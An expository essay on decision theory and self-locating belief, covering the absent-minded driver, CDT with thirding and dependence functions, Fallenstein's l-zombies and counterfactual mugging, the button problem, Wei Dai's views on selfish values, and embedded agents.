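Economists came to the same subject through a problem about memory. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), a man in a bar plans his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area and gets 0. If he leaves at the second, he gets home and gets 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel and gets 1. The exits look alike, and he knows he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

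Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* treats the problem as relevant to Newcomb's because the driver's two decisions are correlated, even though nobody predicts or copies him. The correlation comes purely from his poor memory. He has to use the same policy at both exits, just as an original and its copy do.

If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by tossing a coin at each exit. Suppose he continues with probability p each time. He reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so his plan is worth

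V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit and thinks again. If he follows his plan, he always arrives at the first exit and arrives at the second two times out of three. By thirding, which Piccione and Rubinstein call having "consistent" beliefs, he should give the first exit a credence of 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. If he now picks a new value of p to use from here on, he will expect

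0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. He wants to abandon the plan he made in the bar, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew that he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox.

They also consider a driver who treats himself as a series of separate selves. The self at each exit decides only what to do there and expects any other self to keep to the plan. If he is at the first exit and continues, his later self will go on to the motel with probability 2/3 and turn off for home with probability 1/3, so continuing has an expected payoff of 2. The table shows his options.

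| | First exit (0.6) | Second exit (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Leave the highway | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

He reasons causally, considering only what this one act will bring about. With thirding, he values continuing and leaving equally, at 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. A halfer would have credence 2/3 that he is at the first exit. He would value continuing at 5/3 and leaving at 4/3, so he would want to continue more often than he planned. He would be indifferent only if he planned to continue about 74% of the time, but that plan is worth about 1.32, slightly less than the original plan's 4/3.

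Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that a driver has different things to consider in the bar and at the exit, but deny that there is any paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein reply to this and other responses in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), where they say they originally aimed to point out major problems with the usual way of modelling decisions by forgetful agents. The paradox depends on what the driver thinks he is choosing. The calculation that gave 1/3 assumes that he can change his behaviour at both exits if he is at the first, but only at one if he is at the second. It also assumes that he still uses a credence of 0.6 that comes from the old plan.

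### Why thirding works

The driver's indifference is an instance of a general result that Piccione and Rubinstein proved. A CDT agent can keep to a policy if the policy is what Cooper and colleagues call "ratifiable", meaning that an agent that expects to follow it finds no single act with a higher expected value than the acts the policy uses. If every part of the world that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent, and the agent uses thirding, then every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under CDT.

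The proof compares a small change in the policy with a single change in an act. If the driver raises p slightly, his plan changes in value at the rate 4 − 6p. At an exit, his credences are 1/(1 + p) for the first and p/(1 + p) for the second. Continuing instead of leaving gains him 4 − 3p at the first and loses him 3 at the second. On average, he gains

[(4 − 3p) − 3p]/(1 + p) = (4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

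This is the rate at which the whole plan improves, divided by the expected number of exits he reaches. The same is true in general, because a small change in the policy can matter at every visit to a decision point, and under thirding, the credence in each decision point is proportional to its expected visits. No small change improves the best policy, so no single act looks better either.

Cooper and colleagues also cite a 2016 result by Jessica Taylor that relates this to UDT. According to this result, when an agent chooses from its current observation alone, with no memory of earlier ones, CDT with thirding permits every policy that UDT would choose. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging both meet this condition if the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

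CDT can also permit a policy that is not the best one. Suppose the driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for passing both. He should always continue, which gets him 2. But if he expects himself always to leave, he can be sure that he is at the first exit, since he would never get past it. If he continued just this once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0 instead of 1. CDT therefore permits him to keep leaving, because he would gain only by continuing at both exits, and at each exit he can change only his choice there. An updateless agent compares whole policies, so he always continues.

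### Predictors that aren't copies

Exact copies are a special case. A predictor may be less consistent than the agent, or respond to the agent's policy in some complicated way. Cooper and colleagues describe this with a "dependence function", which maps each policy the agent might follow to the policy it then expects some other part of the world to follow. Let p be the agent's probability of taking one box, and F(p) the predictor's probability of filling the box. Then F(p) = p for a predictor that simulates the agent perfectly, and F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p for the 75% predictor. Cooper and colleagues leave open what makes the other part of the world depend on the agent.

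In their main example, the police have caught identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, robbing a bank. Each can cooperate with her sister by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a drug that prevents new memories and faces the choice twice. She counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times.

| Dorothea's payoff | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
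|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Theodora reasons much as Dorothea does, but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would cooperate only 5/6 of the time if Dorothea were certain to cooperate, and would still cooperate 1/6 of the time if Dorothea were certain to defect.

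Three simulations per awakening can produce this formula. Suppose that at each awakening, Theodora runs three copies of Dorothea, then does what the majority do with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Theodora's chance of cooperating is then exactly F(p). Dorothea can therefore reason as if Theodora ran six simulations of her over the two awakenings. Including Dorothea herself, there are seven instances, so thirding gives her a 1/7 chance of being the real Dorothea and a 6/7 chance of being a simulation.

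If Dorothea is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that awakening from 1/6 to 5/6. That is worth 3 to Dorothea, provided that Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

(6/7) × 3 × F(p) × (4/3)p(1 − p) − (1/7) × 2.

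CDT permits a policy that mixes the two acts only if this is zero, which happens at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. It also permits p = 0, because an agent that expects all its copies to defect knows that they never disagree, so its vote can't change the majority. In advance, Dorothea's policy is worth 2 − 2p + 3F(p)².

| Permitted chance of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
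| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best of all, and the second is the worst. The causal reasoner can justify the best policy once she expects to follow it, but if she expects to follow one of the others, her beliefs about where she is won't lead her to switch to the best one.

### When can simulations imitate a predictor?

Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model of this kind exists only if the dependence function can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts with no negative coefficients. If such a polynomial has degree at most N, then N simulations are enough.

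The function 4p(1 − p) fails this test. A predictor with this function is certain to choose A if the agent chooses A half the time, and certain to choose B if the agent always chooses B. To implement the function by running copies of the agent, the predictor must therefore choose B whenever all the copies choose B. But if the agent chooses A half the time, all the copies might still choose B, so the predictor can't be certain to choose A.

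The theorem applies when every dependence function in a problem has an exact model. CDT with thirding then permits a policy if and only if shifting a little probability toward any one act would not raise the ex ante value to first order. Every ex ante optimal policy passes this test, and others may pass it too. The permitted policies don't depend on which exact model the agent uses.

This last point is useful because exact models are never unique. Theodora could run a fourth simulation at each awakening and ignore it. That would bring the number of instances to nine and lower Dorothea's chance of being herself from 1/7 to 1/9. The permitted policies would stay the same, because an ignored simulation has no effect.

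Functions without an exact model can be approximated. In a second version of the twins' problem, Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If she aims to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), so she is as likely to cooperate twice as the medicated Dorothea is to cooperate once. Dorothea's policy is worth 2 + 0.8p + 0.1 in advance, which is highest when p = 1, so she should aim to cooperate for certain.

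A square root isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce Theodora's behaviour exactly. But she could run N copies at each awakening and use the fraction that cooperate in place of p in the formula. With more copies, this fraction comes closer to p and the model becomes more accurate. For large enough N, cooperating for certain is the only policy that CDT permits.

This method works whenever the dependence function is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. Cooper and colleagues prove that for any such series of models that approaches the true function uniformly, there is a series of policies, each permitted in its own model, that approaches the set of ex ante optimal policies. Other policies may also be limits of this kind. Adding tiny ripples to the approximating functions can make them flat at many new points, and CDT may then permit a policy at each of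 these points, so an agent using a strange enough series of models could justify almost any policy.

### Beliefs that depend on the policy

A causal reasoner only needs to know what happens if it deviates slightly from what it expects to do. The third method therefore uses a model that is accurate only near the expected policy. If the agent expected to follow a different policy, it would use a different model, perhaps with a different number of simulations. Such a model exists at a policy exactly when the dependence function is differentiable there, which means that a linear function approximates it well near that policy. If this holds at every policy, CDT permits the same policies as in the theorem for exact models.

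In the second version of the twins' problem, one simulation at each awakening is enough for Dorothea to keep to her plan when her policy is close to certain cooperation. She assigns probability 1/3 to being the real Dorothea and 2/3 to being one of the two simulations, so cooperating is better by (2/3) × 1.2 − (1/3) × 1.6 = 4/15.

Cooper and colleagues then leave out the simulations altogether. In "Generalised Generalised Thirding", the agent may believe that it is the predictor, or whatever else depends on it. Each such part of the world has a weight ρ and a rule τ that says how the agent's act changes what that part does. For a small step ε from the agent's policy π toward another policy π′, they have to satisfy

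F(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F(π) + ερ[τ(π′) − F(π)],

with an error that shrinks faster than ε. The agent's credence that it is in a given situation is proportional to the weight of whatever acts there, multiplied by the expected number of times the situation arises.

If every dependence function is differentiable, suitable weights and rules always exist. As in the earlier theorem, a policy is permitted if and only if no small move toward any act improves its ex ante value at a positive rate, so every ex ante optimal policy is permitted. If a model with N simulations is available, the agent can set ρ = N and get exactly the beliefs that thirding gives in that model.

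The weights chosen for Dorothea are 0.8 for the medicated version of herself and 2 for Theodora at each awakening. Her credence that she is herself is then 0.8/4.8, or 1/6. The table compares the methods on this one problem.

| Method | Chance of being herself | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| N copies at each awakening, N large | 1/(2N + 1) | About 0.8/(2N + 1) |
| Local model with one copy at each awakening | 1/3 | 4/15 |
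| Generalised Generalised Thirding, weights 0.8 and 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In every row, the advantage is the rate at which Dorothea's ex ante value improves as she cooperates more (0.8), divided by the total weight of all the instances. Her decision would be the same whether she used one copy per awakening and gave a 2/3 chance to being a simulation, or used a thousand and was almost certain that she was one.

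These credences are therefore hard to read as ordinary beliefs about what is happening. Aaronson's chooser thinks the predictor really is running a copy, and anyone who read the log of the predictor's computer could find out if he was wrong. In the twins' problem, Dorothea could not find out whether her chance of being herself is 1/3 or 1/6, because Theodora isn't running any simulations. The credences are weights that make a causal calculation give the right sign. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they start from good policies and look for beliefs that justify them.

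A causal decision theorist may also ask why a good policy needs this justification. The method uses an evidential standard to judge policies, so a dependence function can describe anything that the agent's policy is evidence about. Suppose a predictor works from church membership lists, and the agent takes its own choice as evidence of what the lists contain. The method may then require the agent to give some credence to being a forecast made from a list. Somebody who takes both boxes because the choice can't affect the lists is unlikely to accept that.

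### The poisoned wine

Cooper and colleagues assume that separate instances of an agent randomise independently. They test this with a game in which an agent can take one of two boxes for $1, or take neither. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if the simulation takes neither. With independent randomisation, the best policy is to toss a coin to pick a box, which earns 50 cents on average, and CDT with thirding permits only this policy.

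If the original and the simulation must always do the same thing, picking a box always loses $1, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither will think each box has a 50% chance of holding $3, so if it is the original, taking one would gain it 50 cents on average. As long as the agent gives some chance to being the original, no change in its credences will make CDT permit taking neither.

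The methods also fail if the predictor's response can change discontinuously with the agent's probability of acting. In the paper's example, an agent receives a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor worked out whether the agent would drink with any probability above zero, and poisoned the wine if so. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. If the agent drinks with probability p, the dependence function is 0 at p = 0 and 1 everywhere else. The policy's expected value is −100p, so the only ex ante optimal policy is never to drink.

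Suppose a causal reasoner expects to follow that policy. If it is the predictor's simulation, its choice makes no difference, since the original won't drink the wine whether or not it is poisoned. If it is the original, the wine is safe because the predictor foresaw that it wouldn't drink, so drinking would gain it 1. As long as it gives any credence to being the original, it prefers to drink, so CDT doesn't permit the only good policy.

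Cooper and colleagues prove that this happens under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. First, if an exact copy of the agent might exist, the agent must give some credence to being that copy, and must think that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to do the same. Second, the agent must give no credence to situations that have zero probability under its policy.

The predictor has to read the agent's policy directly to detect every probability of drinking above zero, because simulations alone could miss a small one. Suppose it instead ran N copies of the agent and poisoned the wine if any of them drank. If the agent drank with a small enough probability p, the chance of poison would be about Np. The policy's value would be about p − 101Np², which is highest at p = 1/(202N). With a thousand copies, the best policy is to drink about once in 200,000 times, and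 CDT permits this.

In the original example, an updateless agent compares 0 with −100p and doesn't drink. A causal reasoner could also refuse the wine if it gave some credence to standing in front of poisoned wine, even though it expects never to drink. But its own policy makes that situation impossible, so the second condition rules out that credence. Cooper and colleagues consider dropping the condition, but find that a theory that always permitted the best policy would then, in some problems, permit every policy that gives both acts a nonzero probability.

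## Can an agent conclude from its own experience that it exists?

An agent that might be a predictor's simulation can at least be sure that something is running it. But a predictor may only reason about how an agent would respond, without running a copy of it. Anyone who hears Omega ask for $100 can seemingly rule out being merely hypothetical, because a hypothetical person doesn't hear anything. Benja Fallenstein examined this inference in 2014 using the idea of an l-zombie.

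### A mind that nobody runs

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that has an ordinary human body and brain and behaves like everybody else but isn't conscious. An l-zombie ("l" for "logical") has no body or brain. It is a person who could have existed but doesn't. Some computer program, if run, would compute all of this person's thoughts and, at some point, the person saying "I think, therefore I am". But nobody ever runs the program, so nobody has the thoughts. The definition assumes that a computation produces experience only if something physical carries it out.

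Fallenstein doubts that l-zombies exist. If space is infinite, as the evidence seems to suggest, every physically possible human brain probably exists somewhere. But nobody can be certain of that, so Fallenstein asks how people should reason in a smaller universe that contains only some of the possible people.

Suppose somebody in that universe reasons, "I have conscious experiences, so I am not an l-zombie." An l-zombie's program contains the same reasoning. If the person therefore stops counting their own existence as evidence, they should conclude that they are almost certainly an l-zombie, because possible people vastly outnumber the people a small universe can hold. They might reply that their world seems to follow simple physical laws, which makes it a likely sort of world to exist. But there are also possible programs in which a person merely remembers seeing evidence for simple laws.

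Fallenstein avoids the problem by judging the inference as a rule that a mind follows whether or not anybody runs it. If real people conclude that they exist, then so do l-zombies, the minds that nobody runs, and the l-zombies are wrong. But nobody ever has an l-zombie's thoughts, so whenever somebody really thinks "I exist", it is true. Fallenstein therefore provisionally accepts the rule.

Acting on the rule is also harmless, as long as nothing real depends on what l-zombies would do. A predictor can make real outcomes depend on that. In Fallenstein's version of counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin with a 1/1,000 chance of landing heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks the agent whether to save or destroy humanity. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have saved humanity only if it predicted that the agent would answer "destroy" when asked.

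If the coin lands tails, nobody hears Omega announce heads. If Omega makes its forecast without running a copy, the person who would have heard the announcement is an l-zombie, and humanity's survival depends on what that l-zombie would say. It might reason, "I can hear this, so the coin landed heads, so I should answer 'save'," and humanity would then die. Judged in advance, a policy of answering "destroy" saves humanity with probability 0.999, compared with 0.001 for "save". Fallenstein concludes that the agent has no evidence about the coin, since its thought process exists as the same mathematical object in both worlds and gives the same answer in both.

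*SUDT* extends this to Psy-Kosh's problem, in which Omega questions a million people if a coin lands heads and only one if it lands tails. If the coin lands tails and Omega picks somebody else, the version of you that hears the question is an l-zombie. Omega never uses the l-zombie's answer, but the person Omega does pick reasons the same way and gives the same answer. Fallenstein adds that the argument is stronger if there are no l-zombies, because then every possible version of the problem has somebody who experiences it.

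### A coin tossed a million years ago

In 2010, Fallenstein had held a narrower view. An agent that expects to meet Omega tomorrow would want to change itself today into one that pays, and Fallenstein thought this was the only reason to pay. Now suppose Omega says that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Paying could only have helped in a world with a green sky, and everyone has always seen a blue one, so nobody has ever had a reason to become an agent that pays in this case. On the 2010 view, the agent should refuse.

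By 2014 Fallenstein thought that the agent should pay. If Omega had turned the sky green, the people who remember a blue sky would be l-zombies, and Omega would have decided whether to give the reward by working out what they would do. An l-zombie would also reason that the sky has always been blue and that the green-sky world is therefore unreal, so real people cannot be the only ones who reason this way.

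As in Nesov's problem, the argument for paying relies on an imaginary earlier viewpoint, because real people may never have thought a green sky was as likely as a blue one.

But the 2010 view has its own difficulty. As one commenter observed, knowing that the sky is blue makes no difference until the agent knows what the colour implies. Before Omega explains the rules, blue could just as well be the colour that brings the reward. An agent that considered this early enough would have had a reason to commit to paying, since it would gain $10,000 if blue brought the reward and lose only $100 if it didn't.

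### How to act and how to feel

An agent that answers "destroy" has, by its prior beliefs, almost certainly saved humanity, and Fallenstein asks whether it should be cheerful. The agent actually hears the question only if the coin landed heads, in which case humanity is about to die. If the coin landed tails, the agent is an l-zombie, and nobody feels the cheerfulness its program specifies. Fallenstein therefore advises answering "destroy" and being deeply sad.

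A commenter disagreed, arguing that someone who makes a good choice and saves humanity should be happy, because feelings ought to match preferences. But in this problem, anyone who actually felt happy that humanity would survive would be mistaken.

A well-designed AI might not need "I compute, therefore I am" as a basic principle. But Fallenstein, as a human, still wants to know what the physical world is probably like, even though an agent should act on prior probabilities.

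The same separation matters in a disagreement with Wei Dai. In the 2010 post *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, Dai imagines that Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago, predicted whether you would press a button, and tossed a coin. If the coin landed tails, Omega did nothing. If it landed heads, Omega set the device to destroy the Earth right after you press the button, or immediately if it had predicted you wouldn't. An agent that updates on being alive won't press, because the device didn't go off a million years ago and pressing might set it off now. Judged before the coin toss, though, pressing gives humanity an extra million years if the coin lands heads.

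The Great Filter is a supposed barrier that stops nearly all planets from producing a lasting civilisation. Dai thought that people who could choose where to put the barrier should put it in their future, and so should count it as good news to learn that it is there. By 2014 Fallenstein agreed with Dai about the choice but did not think the news was good, because people who learn that the barrier is ahead of them have learned that their own world is in danger, even if they would have chosen to put it there.

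### The button problem

Refusing to pay Omega at least looks sensible, but Fallenstein thinks updating leads to plainly bad decisions in some other problems, where the agent's policy affects whether the person making the decision exists.

Suppose you wake up in the year 2100. Omega explains that it put you into suspended animation in 2014, and hands you a button. Pressing it lowers your utility by 1 and does nothing else. Omega gives you the button if humanity has survived and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that you wouldn't. Otherwise, it wakes you without giving you a button.

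Suppose humanity's survival is worth 1,000, the odds of survival are even, and Omega's prediction has a 1% chance of being wrong. There are four possible worlds.

| World | Prior probability | You would press | You would not press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives, prediction right | 0.495 | Button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
| Humanity survives, prediction wrong | 0.005 | No button, 1,000 | Button, 1,000 |
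| Humanity lost, prediction right | 0.495 | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Humanity lost, prediction wrong | 0.005 | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

What Fallenstein calls naive Bayesian decision theory keeps only the worlds in which somebody really holds the button. Let m(w, f) be 1 if that happens in world w under policy f, and 0 if it doesn't. The theory gives each policy the value

N(f) = [Σ_w P(w) × m(w, f) × U(w, f)] / [Σ_w P(w) × m(w, f)].

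If your policy is to press, you hold the button in the first and last rows. Humanity has survived with probability 0.495/0.5, or 99%, and the policy's value is 0.99 × 999 − 0.01 × 1, which is 989. If your policy is not to press, you hold the button in the two middle rows. Humanity has survived with probability 1%, and the value is 10. Under this theory, you should therefore press.

But your policy affects only whether you get the button in a world where humanity has survived or in one where it hasn't. It doesn't affect whether humanity survives, just as the homeowner's policy determines when she gets a letter about termites but not whether she has them. The updateless formula weights the outcomes in each column by their prior probabilities and adds them up. Pressing is worth 499.5 and not pressing is worth 500. The difference is the 1 you lose by pressing, multiplied by the 50% chance of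 receiving a button.

A commenter thought that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should press the button too. Another replied that the two problems differ, because committing beforehand to taking one box gets $1,000,000 put in it, while committing beforehand to pressing the button does nothing for humanity.

The example is an argument against updating only if the agent also treats its own choice as evidence. A causal reasoner who updates has some fixed credence that humanity survived, sees that pressing can't change whether it did, and keeps the 1 unit. Fallenstein's framework includes only worlds, policies and outcomes, not causal relations, so it can't represent this reasoning. Such a reasoner would still refuse to pay in the green-sky problem unless it thought it might be a simulation.

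### Giving no value to worlds without the observer

One repair Fallenstein tried for the naive theory was to rule out a world only if no policy would lead to the agent holding the button there. This gives the right answer here, because every row of the table includes a button under one policy or the other, so the agent rules nothing out. Fallenstein found the rule arbitrary, since its advice could change depending on which actions one considers possible.

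The other repair, pseudo-Bayesian decision theory, keeps the prior probabilities but gives a utility of zero to any world in which nobody makes the observation. It treats updating as a kind of indifference, in which the agent accepts that other worlds are possible but doesn't care what happens in them. Each policy is worth

Q(f) = Σ_w P(w) × m(w, f) × U(w, f).

This is the numerator of the naive formula. If the agent's policy doesn't affect where it exists, the denominator is the same for every policy, so both theories lead to the same choice. In the button problem, the policy does affect where somebody holds the button, but the total probability that somebody holds it is 0.5 either way. Pressing is now worth 494.5 and not pressing 5, half their earlier values, so the repaired theory leads to the same mistake.

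An agent could have such preferences, but it would have to be indifferent to all of humanity in any world where Omega didn't give it a button, including a version of itself that was identical until a few seconds earlier. Fallenstein thinks hardly anybody is selfish in this way.

The theory also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Normally, adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change which policy is best. But suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button, and the world with the agent in it has a utility of 3. Pressing is worth 3 and not pressing is worth 0, so the agent presses. If we subtract 5 from every utility, pressing is worth −2, but not pressing is still worth 0 because the theory assigns zero to worlds without the agent, so the agent doesn't press. Fallenstein can't find anything in the ordinary idea of updating that would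 determine how good it is not to exist.

These problems help answer the reader of *SUDT* who defended refusing Omega by arguing that an agent might care only about its own world. Fallenstein replied that indifference to other worlds doesn't always lead to the same choices as updating. Fallenstein also gave a more personal reason. After imagining being an l-zombie whose choice could affect the real world, Fallenstein wrote, "I definitely don't completely stop caring."

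### Does a program have an output if nobody runs it?

Many of Fallenstein's readers objected that l-zombies can't be wrong, because a program that nobody runs doesn't say or conclude anything. It would say "I am conscious" if somebody ran it, but then it would be right. One commenter accused Fallenstein of mixing two suppositions, taking the statement from a world where the program runs and checking it against a world where it doesn't. Another compared an l-zombie to a pocket calculator that nobody switches on, which will never display the sum of 6 and 9.

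Scott Garrabrant answered that pi has a googolth digit even if nobody calculates it, and that a decision procedure likewise has an output. His opponents replied that pi is the same whether or not anyone calculates it, while a program has to run before it outputs anything. Another reader pointed out that statisticians routinely study "potential outcomes", such as how much a plot of land would have yielded with a fertiliser it never received. Eventually, Garrabrant and the commenter with the calculator agreed that an l-zombie has an output only in the sense that it would return one if it were run.

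This is enough for Omega, whose forecast depends on what the agent would say. The objection does show that whenever someone actually thinks "I exist", the thought is true, but Fallenstein had already granted this. An agent that answers "save" because it concludes that it must exist will still give Omega a reason to destroy humanity on tails.

Other readers doubted that Omega could make a good forecast without running the program. One imagined Bob, who says that his computer has no JavaScript interpreter, only a tool that reads JavaScript code and works out what it would output. Alice answers that such a tool is an interpreter. Fallenstein gave the example of a well-known forum member whose comments make it fairly clear, without a simulation, that he would pay Omega. The objector answered that a conscious person had to write those comments. Fallenstein replied that the writer was only thinking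 about Omega's request and had never faced it. Someone else gave the simpler example of a program that has turned 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200. An observer who has never seen its code can guess that it would turn 10,000 into 20,000.

If the sceptics are right that any sufficiently good forecast amounts to running the agent, then no l-zombie hears Omega's request. But the agent that hears it may be a running simulation, so it still has reason not to assume that the coin landed the way Omega says. Fallenstein's argument is needed for forecasts that rely on patterns and indirect evidence.

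It is also hard to say when a physical process counts as running a program. A reader mentioned the old puzzle that the random motion of molecules in a cup of tea can be interpreted as running any program. Fallenstein had no rule for such cases and considered this a weakness of the l-zombie idea.

Some people reject the idea because they don't think a mind has to be run to have experiences. *The mathematical universe*, another forum post, argues that if people can feel equally real whether a hundred computers simulate them or only one, they might also feel real when none do. Facts about the minds in a hypothetical universe would then hold whether or not anybody computed them, just as 2 + 2 is 4 whether or not anybody adds it up. Garrabrant took a similar view. If this view is right, people can't use their experiences to show that something physical is running them, because they would have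 the same experiences if nothing were.

### Caring less about other worlds

In a comment on the button problem, Dai suggested that an agent might be partly updateless, caring less about worlds in which it doesn't exist but still caring somewhat. Let k be the weight it gives those worlds, from 0 if it ignores them to 1 if it is fully updateless.

This compromise does badly in the button problem. Pressing is worth 494.5 + 5k and not pressing is worth 5 + 495k, where k is the fraction of full weight the agent gives other worlds. The agent therefore refrains from pressing only if k is above about 0.999.

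Dai also suggested dividing an agent's preferences into a concern for others that stays the same whatever the agent observes and a concern for itself that changes with its observations. This works better in this case. Humanity's survival contributes 500 under either policy, so only the agent's own loss from pressing matters, and it doesn't press. The same agent would refuse to give Omega $100 of its own money but would answer "destroy" when humanity was at stake.

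It is still unclear where an agent's changing concern for itself comes from and whether the agent should keep it. Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to build a selfish agent. A designer could make the agent care about its own perceptions, as AIXI does, or give it fixed preferences about the world that include a detailed description of itself. Or the agent could start by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

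Only an agent with fixed preferences is content to stay as it is. The other two refuse to pay Omega, although they would have wanted to commit to paying. They also run into trouble when somebody copies them. Suppose one copy must choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, a selfish agent hopes that this copy will choose the 2 units, but afterwards the copy takes the 1 unit for itself. Fixed preferences don't seem to explain human selfishness, though, because people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. One commenter replied that people might not need a description if their preferences point to whoever has them.

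Dai saw two ways for an agent with changing preferences to become consistent. It could freeze its current preferences, or decide that the changes were mistakes and undo them. If it returns to the preferences it had before its first observation, it will no longer be selfish.

These options give different answers to the green-sky problem. An agent that freezes its preferences after seeing a blue sky will never care about anybody who saw a green one, so it refuses to pay. It will still pay if Omega tosses a coin tomorrow, because people in either outcome will remember the same blue sky. Fallenstein held this view in 2010. An agent that rewinds its preferences far enough will care about the green-sky world and pay, as Fallenstein recommended in 2014.

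Dai didn't choose between freezing, rewinding, and keeping a decision theory that looks irrational. In March 2024, he wrote in a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that his position was essentially the same. He thought updating on one's own existence might be correct for people with selfish values, but he wasn't sure it was correct to have such values.

An agent can also sometimes decide how to act from what it cares about, without settling what it should believe. Armstrong (2011) proposes an "anthropic decision theory" that finds the right act without giving an agent a probability for being in one position or another. The right act depends on whether the agent is selfish or altruistic. For example, suppose Sleeping Beauty is offered a bet at each awakening that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. If she cares about the total over all her awakenings, she accepts, because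 she gains an average of 50 cents per run. If she cares about the average per awakening, the bet is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3, a loss of 50 cents, and she refuses. In both cases, she can decide without saying how likely heads is now that she is awake.

### Is the agent an algorithm or a physical thing?

Fallenstein's argument for paying treats the agent as a mathematical process that is present in both worlds, but a person who identifies with a particular body can object that the body is present in only one. *Your existence is informative* argues that changing the definition of "yourself" doesn't change the evidence. If you accept that other people might exist when you don't, then finding yourself alive is evidence. If you instead define "yourself" as something that always exists, you no longer know whether you are that thing.

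Anthony DiGiovanni asked on the same forum why so many people there are confident that an agent is an algorithm. Most people's intuition that they should cooperate with an exact copy of themselves doesn't settle the question. An EDT agent that thinks of itself as a physical object will also cooperate, because its choice is evidence of what the copy will do. One reply was that an infinite universe would contain exact physical duplicates of everybody. DiGiovanni answered that the disputed cases involve copies that don't physically exist anywhere. DiGiovanni sees algorithms as abstractions that people use to describe physical processes, and thinks it takes a further argument to show that a person should identify with one.

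Dai replied that he had assumed the algorithmic view because it seemed the only way to define decision theory precisely. An AI that knows its own source code S can ask what follows logically from "S outputs X". Dai couldn't see how to define the consequences of a choice for a physical system, since even a superintelligent AI couldn't know every physical detail of itself.

Nate Soares brings the two views closer by distinguishing a person from the part of them that makes a given decision. A predictor may not be able to foresee what someone will draw on a whiteboard but still know whether they will take one box, because a much smaller calculation determines that choice. If the predictor runs the same calculation, the part that decides has physically run in the past, even though the whole person hasn't. Soares therefore says that although he can't control what happened before he arrived, his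 decision algorithm can.

This helps only if we can say which calculation a person's choice depends on. Dai said he didn't know how to apply his definition to people, who don't know their own source code, and that this made him somewhat suspicious of the algorithmic view. DiGiovanni thinks "decision" may be a vague concept. A person can ask what to expect if their brain goes through the process they call deciding to pay, even if they don't know exactly what that process is.

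## How does an embedded agent find itself in the world and imagine acting otherwise?

An agent that knows exactly which program it is must still work out where in the world that program is running. Its input is data, such as the words "full box", while its model of the world may contain only particles and forces. It has to connect the input to the model to learn anything from the input or to see what its response will affect.

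### Linking an input to a physical world

Caspar Oesterheld discusses this link in *Naturalized induction*. In one example, an agent gives equal prior probability to five possible worlds. Two contain no agents, and a third contains no agent that observes what this agent is observing. The agent rules out those three and assigns probability 1/2 to each of the other two. Ruling out a world is easy if it contains only rocks, but it is hard in general because the agent must compare its observations, which are numbers or strings of text, with worlds made of atoms. Rob Bensinger, another forum writer, calls the task of connecting them "building phenomenological bridges".

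Oesterheld gives two problems in which the decision depends on this link. Agents 1 and 2 are similar and want the same things, and each has a room with a button. Agent 1's button creates 1 unit of utility, and agent 2's destroys 50. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you, but you don't know whether agent 2 is similar enough to count as another. In One Button Per Agent, both agents live in the same world. In One Button Per World, each lives in a different possible world, and only one of those worlds is real.

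| Problem | Agent 2 counts as you | Agent 2 doesn't count as you |
|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | CDT and EDT don't press | CDT presses, EDT doesn't |
| One Button Per World | CDT and EDT don't press | CDT and EDT press |

If agent 2 counts as you, you might be agent 2. At even odds, pressing has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50, or −24.5. If agent 2 doesn't count, a CDT agent knows that its own button is the good one. In the first problem, an EDT agent still doesn't press, because pressing would be evidence that agent 2 presses too. In the second problem, CDT and EDT agents both conclude that world 2 isn't real, because they exist and world 2 doesn't contain them.

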